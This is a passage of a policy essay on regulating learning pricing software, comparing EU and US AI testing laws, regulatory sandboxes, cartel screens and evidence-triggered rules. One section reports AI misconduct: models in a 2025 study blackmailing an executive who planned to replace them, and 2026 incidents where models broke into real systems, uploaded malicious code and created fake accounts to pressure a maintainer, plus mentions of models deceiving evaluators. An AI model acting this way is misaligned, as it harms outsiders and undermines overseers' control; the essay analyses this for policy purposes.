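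According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, including by recalling models. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

| Part of the duty | Trading algorithms (MiFID II and Regulation 2017/589) | Large financial firms (DORA) | Most capable AI models (AI Act and code of practice) |
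|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The firm itself | Outside testers at least every third time, and always for the most significant banks | The developer and, normally, independent evaluators |
| Against which behaviours | Unintended behaviour, disorderly trading, failure in stressed markets | Break-ins, under at least three scenarios | Four named risks, any other systemic risks, and unexpected behaviour |
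| How hard | Before release, plus a yearly stress test at twice the peak volume of the past six months | At least 12 weeks, on live systems, without the defenders' knowledge | With state-of-the-art methods, in conditions close to expected use |
| Who sees the result | Senior management and internal auditors, and the regulator on request | The regulator, which receives a summary | The Commission's AI Office, which receives a detailed report |
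| What a failure triggers | The firm must fix any deficiencies found in its yearly review | The firm must explain each weakness and plan how to fix it | The developer must not proceed until it judges the risks acceptable |

The code attaches the strictest consequence to a failure, but it lets the developer write the criteria for failing. Although the developer must justify those criteria to the AI Office and include a margin for uncertainty, it still has considerable freedom to decide what is acceptable. The bank has less freedom, because its result depends on whether outsiders reach the agreed targets in its systems. But a bank that fails can stay open while it makes repairs.

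None of the three duties clearly covers a pricing program that learns to collude. The code comes closest, because it lists "colluding" with other AI systems among the tendencies that developers should consider as possible sources of risk. But price collusion is not one of the four risks that every developer must assess, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people. Other risks count only if they are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Since Riemer and colleagues found that small, openly available models also colluded, a developer could argue that price collusion does not qualify. A legislature that wanted developers to test for price collusion would do better to name it in the law.

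### Disclosure and audits in American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the largest AI developers, but none of them prescribes an adversarial test. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The state can fine a developer that does not follow its own framework. A developer that skips adversarial testing by outsiders would therefore break the law if its framework promised that testing, but otherwise might not.

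New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, and a first violation will carry a fine of up to $1 million.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and reported them honestly. That makes a published framework more believable, but it doesn't improve the tests themselves.

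| Law | Adversarial testing | Disclosure | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Not prescribed, but developers must follow their own frameworks | Yes | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Not prescribed | Yes | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not prescribed | Yes | Yes, every year from 2028 |

Disclosure is still useful when nobody knows which test is best, because developers can try different methods and outsiders can compare them and criticise the weak ones. Disclosure works less well for a harm that the developer has no reason to look for. All three laws are about catastrophes, so a developer could comply with them without checking whether its model helps petrol stations overcharge drivers.

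### From a simulation to real systems

Laws that require this kind of testing are based partly on behaviour that researchers have seen only in simulations. One such behaviour has since appeared in real systems, although not through ordinary use.

In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, a model handling email at a fictional company read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of runs, and some other developers' models did so in about 80 percent. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to pursue their goals. It said it had seen no evidence of this behavior in real deployments.

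Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

The mistake let the models reach real systems, but Anthropic judged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had also misbehaved, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

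In a separate incident in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. The institute says no harm resulted.

It then replayed the scenario to find out why and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. A mistaken belief that the target was fictional therefore cannot be the main explanation. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

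These incidents are stronger evidence than the 2025 simulation because the systems and the people were real, but they don't show what happens in ordinary use. The testers had given the models hacking exercises, and the institute had removed safeguards that normally protect the public. Testers also look for conditions that bring out bad behaviour, so the rate of incidents in their tests is a poor guide to the rate among customers.

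The conduct also differed, in that the models in the 2025 study mostly acted against their own fictional employer, whereas those in 2026 attacked strangers while carrying out a task. The later incidents support the broader concern that models will take harmful steps to reach a goal, but they do not confirm the blackmail result.

A regulator could reasonably raise the earlier inequality's p, the chance that the laboratory behaviour carries over to ordinary use. One possible reason for keeping p low was that a model might behave better if its victims were real, but the institute's replays are evidence against that. Unlike a simulation, these tests also involved outsiders who had not agreed to take part, so anyone who suffered a loss might have a legal claim against the tester without waiting for the same thing to happen in a commercial product.

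### Cars that passed in the laboratory

The main weakness of a required test is that a product can pass it and behave differently in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case. Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. They reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, was mostly within the limit on the road as well, so diesel emission controls could work outside the laboratory.

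Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had installed software to recognise the official test. The test was easy to recognise, since the car followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers and nobody turned the steering wheel. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU added road tests, which it had already been preparing, to its laboratory tests. They became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. A portable instrument now measures emissions in real traffic, where speeds and conditions vary. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, a generous allowance but far below the multiples measured in the Volkswagens.

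A supplier of pricing software could create the same kind of gap without cheating. If the regulator publishes its simulated market and the supplier retrains its program until it passes, the program will compete in that market but perhaps not in others. Regulators could reduce this problem by keeping some test markets secret and changing them regularly. AI models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and under the EU's code of practice, developers should minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators.

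The closest equivalent of a road test would be to examine the program while it sets prices for real customers, with its owner's actual settings and rivals. A regulator could test the program with the deliberate price cuts described earlier, but would first need a seller's cooperation or the power to require it.

### Other objections to required tests

Testers can miss failures they don't think to look for. Probably nobody would have tested whether a boat-racing program would drive in circles. This is a serious problem for learning systems, whose worst strategies may be ones that people have not imagined. Open-ended testing partly addresses it by letting testers look for anything surprising instead of working through a list. Testers can also use a learning program to search for failures, much as Mizuta's program found market manipulation. A regulator could add each new laboratory demonstration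 to the required tests, which would put the evidence to use even while its relevance to real markets is uncertain.

Passing a test doesn't prove that a system is safe, though customers, courts and even regulators may take it as proof. Suppose testers put the cooling system through 300 randomly chosen situations and the batteries never overheat. A system that failed in 1 percent of situations would have only a 5 percent chance of passing, so the testers can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is lower. But a system that failed in 0.1 percent of situations would pass 74 percent of the time. If 1,000 warehouses used that system and every day each met one situation like those tested, batteries would overheat somewhere about once a day.

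Adversarial testers choose the hardest situations they can find, which makes them more likely to discover a rare failure. But if they find none, nobody can calculate a failure rate from that result. DORA takes a sensible approach: a firm that completes its test receives an attestation that the test followed the rules, not that the firm is secure. A law on pricing programs could do the same, and could leave the supplier liable if the program later caused harm.

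Testing costs burden small firms more because a test costs about the same however many customers a product has. If a test of a pricing program cost $50,000, a supplier with 1,000 customers would need to recover $50 from each, but a new supplier with ten customers would need to recover $5,000 from each. A demanding testing requirement could therefore protect established suppliers from competition, which would work against the law's aim of lowering prices.

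Existing laws mostly deal with this by limiting who has to test. DORA's rules normally apply to a payment company only if it handles more than €150 billion of payments a year. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. Smaller developers can submit less detailed reports.

Size is a worse guide for pricing software, because two small petrol stations can overcharge a whole town. Putting the duty to test on the supplier would make more sense, so that each station did not have to pay for its own test. Similarly, DORA sometimes lets financial firms that share a technology supplier test it together. The regulator could also provide the simulated markets for free. As with certification, a station with an unusual setup might still need its own test.

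Testing can also cause harm, as the 2026 incidents showed. The European Commission warns that test attacks on a bank's live systems can cause crashes and destroy or expose data. A live test of a pricing program would be less dramatic, but a forced price cut could cost the seller money or start a price war with an innocent competitor.

Testers can avoid most of this by working in a separate environment, as the trading rules require, though their tests will be somewhat less realistic. They could sensibly begin with simulations and run a live test only if the simulations leave an important question open. The live test could start in one small market, with a limit on how far prices may move and someone ready to stop the test.

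The 2026 incidents suggest that when a test might reach the internet, testers should also check the barrier between the model and the outside world themselves, rather than rely on telling the model that nothing is real. DORA requires the people managing a test to assess its dangers beforehand and allows them to suspend it. The tested firm remains fully responsible for any damage, even if outside testers run the test.

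## Sandboxes and monitoring after release

Testing before release ends before a pricing program meets real rivals and customers. A regulator can learn what happens next by supervising a limited trial in a real market, or by letting firms use the program freely and monitoring the results. Either approach could supply the field evidence that experiments lack, but only if it is designed to suit the harm in question.

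### From application to exit

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, for financial technology. An applicant had to show that its product was new, could benefit consumers and was ready to test, and that the firm needed the sandbox to test it. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), the first two rounds attracted 146 applications. The FCA accepted 50, and 41 firms ran a test.

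After acceptance, the firm and the regulator agree on the terms. *Pricing Algorithms and Antitrust Enforcement* (Van Cleynenbreugel, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The firm gives the regulator technical and economic information about its product, and the regulator assigns a case officer or team to watch how the product works in a particular place and period. The regulator may also relax some rules. The FCA could grant a restricted licence, waive one of its own rules, or promise in writing not to take enforcement action if the firm kept to the plan, but it could not stop customers from suing.

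The FCA also required safeguards. For example, firms limited the number of customers, and those testing automated investment advice had qualified advisers check the software's recommendations. Tests usually lasted up to six months. The firm then wrote a final report, which the FCA reviewed. Van Cleynenbreugel explains that a regulator can then apply its existing rules to the product, write new ones, or leave the product unregulated.

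More than fifty countries have copied the regulatory sandbox, and the best evidence on its effects concerns firms' funding. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, used differences in when firms entered the UK scheme to estimate its effects. After entering, firms raised 15 percent more capital, and their probability of raising any rose by 50 percent. They were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found some benefits beyond the firms that took part.

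Funding is a fair test of a scheme meant partly to help start-ups raise money. But Cornelli and colleagues did not measure whether the sandbox prevented harm to customers. Funding is a poor substitute for that measurement, because a pricing program that raised its users' profits by colluding would probably attract investors too.

### The AI Act's sandboxes

The AI Act requires every EU member state to operate at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other states. In 2026, the European Union amended the Act to postpone the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027 and to allow the Commission's AI Office to run its own sandbox for some systems. As of August 2025, only Spain had a working AI sandbox (Marcelin, 2026, *AI regulatory sandboxes*). Spain's sandbox started with 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority used the experience to write guidelines for other firms.

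Under the amended rules in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, a developer and the authority agree on a plan, which may include supervised testing in real conditions. The authority can suspend the test if it finds a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce. After the test, the authority writes an exit report on the results and lessons.

Participants remain liable for any damage their experiment causes to others. But if they follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, they cannot be fined for breaking the AI Act. They are protected from fines under another law only if the authority responsible for that law helped supervise the test and gave guidance on complying. A supplier that tested a pricing program without involving the competition authority could therefore still be fined under competition law.

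These sandboxes are also poorly suited to discovering learned collusion. Their supervisors look mainly for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes*, the draft rules would admit only systems that are not yet on the market or are undergoing significant modification. An unmodified program that had been learning in use for a year would therefore be excluded. The authority may publish an exit report only if the developer agrees. It must publish its annual reports, or summaries of them, which cover incidents and lessons but may be too general to help an economist.

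In December 2026, EU member states agreed on common principles for all kinds of sandboxes, which may include temporary exemptions from legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles come from a Commission proposal that *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes as non-binding.

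### Texas, Utah and the SANDBOX Act

Utah created its AI sandbox in 2024, and one in Texas took effect in January 2026. Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal version, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025.

| | Utah | Texas | SANDBOX Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | Department of Information Resources | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy |
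| Length of a trial | 12 months, with one extension of up to 12 more | Up to 36 months, or longer for good cause | Two years, renewable up to a total of ten |
| What the firm gains | Terms set by agreement, such as lower fines or time to correct a violation | Protection from state penalties under the rules waived | Waiver or modification of federal agency rules |
| Main safeguards | Limits on users and places, set in each agreement | Quarterly reports on performance, risks and feedback | A plan to reduce risks to health, safety and consumers |

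Utah's scheme comes closest to basing law on what officials learn. Its office began by studying mental health chatbots, and in 2025 the state passed a law requiring them to disclose that they are AI and restricting the sale of users' data. The SANDBOX Act is more about removing obstacles, since firms would choose which rules they wanted waived. Its waivers could also last ten years, which is long enough that a firm would be operating under different rules rather than taking part in an experiment.

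No state can waive the Sherman Act, so firms in a Utah or Texas pricing trial could still face federal price-fixing claims. That risk matters little when one firm tests its program alone, but much more when competitors take part together.

### A sandbox for pricing programs

De Cooman would let firms test their pricing programs in a secure setting and observe whether prices drift above the competitive level. The competition authority would supervise the tests, advise each firm individually, and learn how these programs behave in real markets.

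Van Cleynenbreugel makes a similar but more detailed proposal. The authority would need a team of economists, competition lawyers and experts on learning programs, and would decide beforehand how to measure anticompetitive behaviour. Any firm could apply if it had already taken steps to comply with competition law and nobody had yet assessed its program. To build trust, the authority could promise immunity from fines or limit private lawsuits during the trial. Greece's competition authority already runs a sandbox for sustainability agreements between firms.

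The entry condition makes sense for a scheme meant to reassure careful firms, but it would produce skewed evidence. Firms that suspect their programs of colluding have little reason to volunteer, so the sandbox would mostly contain programs that don't collude and would reveal little about the rest. Limiting lawsuits is harder to defend, because if the programs did collude, drivers would pay higher prices as part of an experiment they had not agreed to join.

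A more basic problem is that collusion happens between firms. Suppose only one of the two petrol stations enters the sandbox, while a manager sets prices at the other. With no partner to collude with, the program may compete normally. In the German study, margins in small markets rose only when every station had adopted pricing software, so a trial of one station could easily miss the risk.

If the authority admits both stations to the sandbox, it may see the collusion but also help cause it. The owners, who in the earlier example knew nothing of each other's software, might meet at the authority's office and learn that both use programs that can punish price cuts. The authority would also hold both firms' confidential data and advise them both. If it told each firm how quickly to follow a rival's price, it would be coordinating their strategies, much as the hub of a cartel does.

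### A trial that could find collusion

The authority could first run copies of both stations' programs against each other on past costs and demand, without involving customers or telling either owner what the other uses. If the copies collude, a live trial becomes worthwhile.

For the live trial, the regulator could randomly divide towns with two petrol stations into three groups, in which neither station, one station or both stations would get a learning program. Owners would sign up without being told which group they were in or whether their rival had joined, though some might guess from price movements. If margins rose only where both stations had programs, better forecasting by a single station could not explain the rise. The regulator could then examine saved copies of the programs to see whether they had learned to punish price cuts.

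Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose average margins are 8 cents a litre and differ between towns with a standard deviation of 2 cents. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise of 1 cent with a conventional statistical test, the authority would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 1² ≈ 63

towns in each group, or 189 in all. The FCA's first two rounds produced 41 tests, of many different products. A trial would also have to be long, because a six-month test would end before the year's delay seen in Germany was over.

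If the two stations in a town together sold 6 million litres a year, a 1-cent rise would cost their customers €60,000. Across the 63 towns where both stations had programs, the total would be about €3.8 million a year. The authority could require the supplier to deposit that sum in advance and stop the trial once the overcharge reached that amount. Prices in the towns without programs would be a good estimate of the competitive price, so the authority could calculate what drivers were owed.

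### What a cartel screen looks for

Most programs will never enter a sandbox, so authorities also have to look for collusion in ordinary use. A cartel screen searches price data for patterns that competition does not easily explain. The CMA screens with machine learning and AI agents alongside older methods, and treats the results as one part of the evidence in an investigation.

Nazzini and Henderson (2024), in *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic “Collusion”*, list the signs of collusion that economists look for. Prices may vary unusually little, or become more alike across firms as discounts disappear. Margins may rise sharply with no change in costs or demand to explain it. Prices may drop suddenly and then return to their old level, as they would if one firm cheated and the others punished it.

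Low price variation, a possible sign of collusion, is one of the simplest patterns to test for. In *A Variance Screen for Collusion*, Abrantes-Metz and colleagues (2006) found that when a bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16 percent and the standard deviation of prices more than tripled. They then searched for groups of petrol stations with unusually steady prices around Louisville, Kentucky, and found none.

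This screen would probably flag many of Calvano and colleagues' programs, which often settled on one price and stayed there. But two programs that settled on the competitive price would look just as steady. The drop-and-recovery pattern is ambiguous too. Nazzini and Henderson describe a study of Bol.com, a large Dutch and Belgian online marketplace, in which 11 percent of the time prices shot up and then gradually declined. The researchers suspected collusion, but the resetting strategies that Musolff found on Amazon, which people designed, produce similar cycles.

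Screens also need frequent data. In one 30-day sample from Bol.com, the price of a product changed 292 times a day on average. Greece's competition authority collects prices for more than 60,000 online products, but only once a day, so a price cut and the punishment for it could both begin and end between two observations.

Even a good screen produces many false alarms when collusion is rare. Suppose programs collude in 20 of 1,000 markets, and a screen flags 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the others. It flags 16 markets with collusion and 49 without, so about three-quarters of the alarms are false. A flag can be enough reason to ask for a firm's software, but not to fine the firm.

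Authorities have so far relied much more on confessions. Nazzini and Henderson report that over 90 percent of EU cartel prosecutions between 1998 and 2017 came from leniency applications, in which a member of the cartel reports it in return for a lower penalty or none. The CMA now offers leniency to firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and pays up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels. Neither offer helps much with programs that learn to collude by themselves, because people at the firm may not know there is anything to report.

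### Incident reports

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. These deadlines are useful for a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, but they would matter less for a hidden overcharge, because they run only from when the developer learns of the incident, which might be years after the overcharge began.

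SB 53 also separates laboratory evidence from field evidence. When a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, the deception can count as an incident if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, but not if it occurs during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Developers therefore do not have to file a report each time a test provokes such behaviour, but regulators may not hear of it until it happens in use.

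Pricing software would need its own reporting duty. The duty would have to define an incident that a supplier could recognise from its records, since the station owner sees only good profits. For example, the supplier could search for cases in which its program responded to a rival's price cut with a deeper cut and then returned to the old price within a week. One such case could easily be ordinary competition, so the supplier might have to report only when the pattern recurred in the same town.

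### Changes agreed in advance

A learning system can change after its regulator has approved it. The US FDA handles this in medical devices through predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorised in 2022. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but other significant changes still need one.

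Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might let it release versions retrained on images from new scanners, as long as they still find at least 95 percent of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The plan would not cover a version that also detects tumours.

Under a similar plan, a supplier of pricing software might be free to retrain its program on new sales data but need permission to add rivals' prices as an input. After each retraining, the supplier would make a simulated rival cut its price and check whether the program punished the cut.

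The comparison fails because a pricing program may respond to a rival's new program, while a brain scan does not change when another hospital buys new software. The plan would therefore also have to cover changes at rival stations, and the supplier would need a way to learn of them.

### Rules that wait for evidence

A legislature can pass a rule now that takes effect only if specified evidence appears. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes this approach for AI developers, who would have to have certain protections in place if a model gained a certain dangerous ability. Supporters and opponents of regulation can agree on what would count as proof before they know which side it will favour. But the rule is useless if nobody collects the evidence, so duties to collect it have to begin immediately.

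For petrol stations, suppliers would start by registering which stations use their learning programs and saving a copy of each program every month. A supplier would introduce its program in randomly chosen towns first, so that the authority could compare 63 towns where both stations had it with 63 where neither did. The authority would measure margins from price records, as economists did in Germany, and would use the second year's figures to give the programs time to learn.

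If the margin were at least 0.8 cents a litre higher in the towns with programs (10 percent of the usual 8 cents), the supplier would have 30 days to hand over its saved copies of the program. The authority would then test copies from the first month and from the second year by forcing price cuts in simulation. If only the later copies punished the cuts, and nobody had rewritten the program in between, the supplier would have to retrain it or withdraw it from towns where both stations used it. If neither set punished the cuts, the authority would look for another cause, such as a price-matching rule.

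With the same variation between towns as before, the trigger would work as follows.

| True rise in margins | Chance that the trigger is reached |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 0.5 cents | 20% |
| 1 cent | 71% |
| 2 cents | Over 99% |

Lowering the trigger to 0.5 cents would catch a 1-cent rise 92 percent of the time, but would raise the rate of false alarms from 1 to 8 percent. That may be worthwhile here, because a false alarm only requires the supplier to provide some files and a simulation, and its product stays on the market. A trigger that led directly to a ban should be higher.

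Suppliers could respond by training their programs to keep margins just below the trigger. Drivers would still overpay, though by less than they might have without the rule.

### When a monitor finds nothing

Suppose that the trigger is not reached, or that a screen runs for a year without an alarm. How reassuring this is depends on the chance that the monitor would have detected collusion if it had been there. Let p be the probability of collusion before the search and d the monitor's chance of detecting it. Leaving false alarms aside, the probability of collusion after a search that finds nothing is

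p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If p was 20 percent, the results are these.

| Chance of detecting collusion | Probability of collusion after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 71% | 7% |
| 90% | 2% |

Nazzini and Henderson cite an estimate that authorities have detected between 10 and 30 percent of cartels since the Second World War. At those rates, a year without an alarm is only weak evidence against collusion. Detection rates may be even lower for learning programs, because economists built their screens from cartels that authorities had caught, and cartels that were never caught may have behaved differently.

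An authority can estimate d by hiding simulated cases of collusion in real price data and counting how many its screen finds. The estimate would apply only to collusion that resembles the simulated cases. Price records from a sandbox trial in which programs actually colluded would make a better test, which is a reason to run such trials even after a screen is in use.
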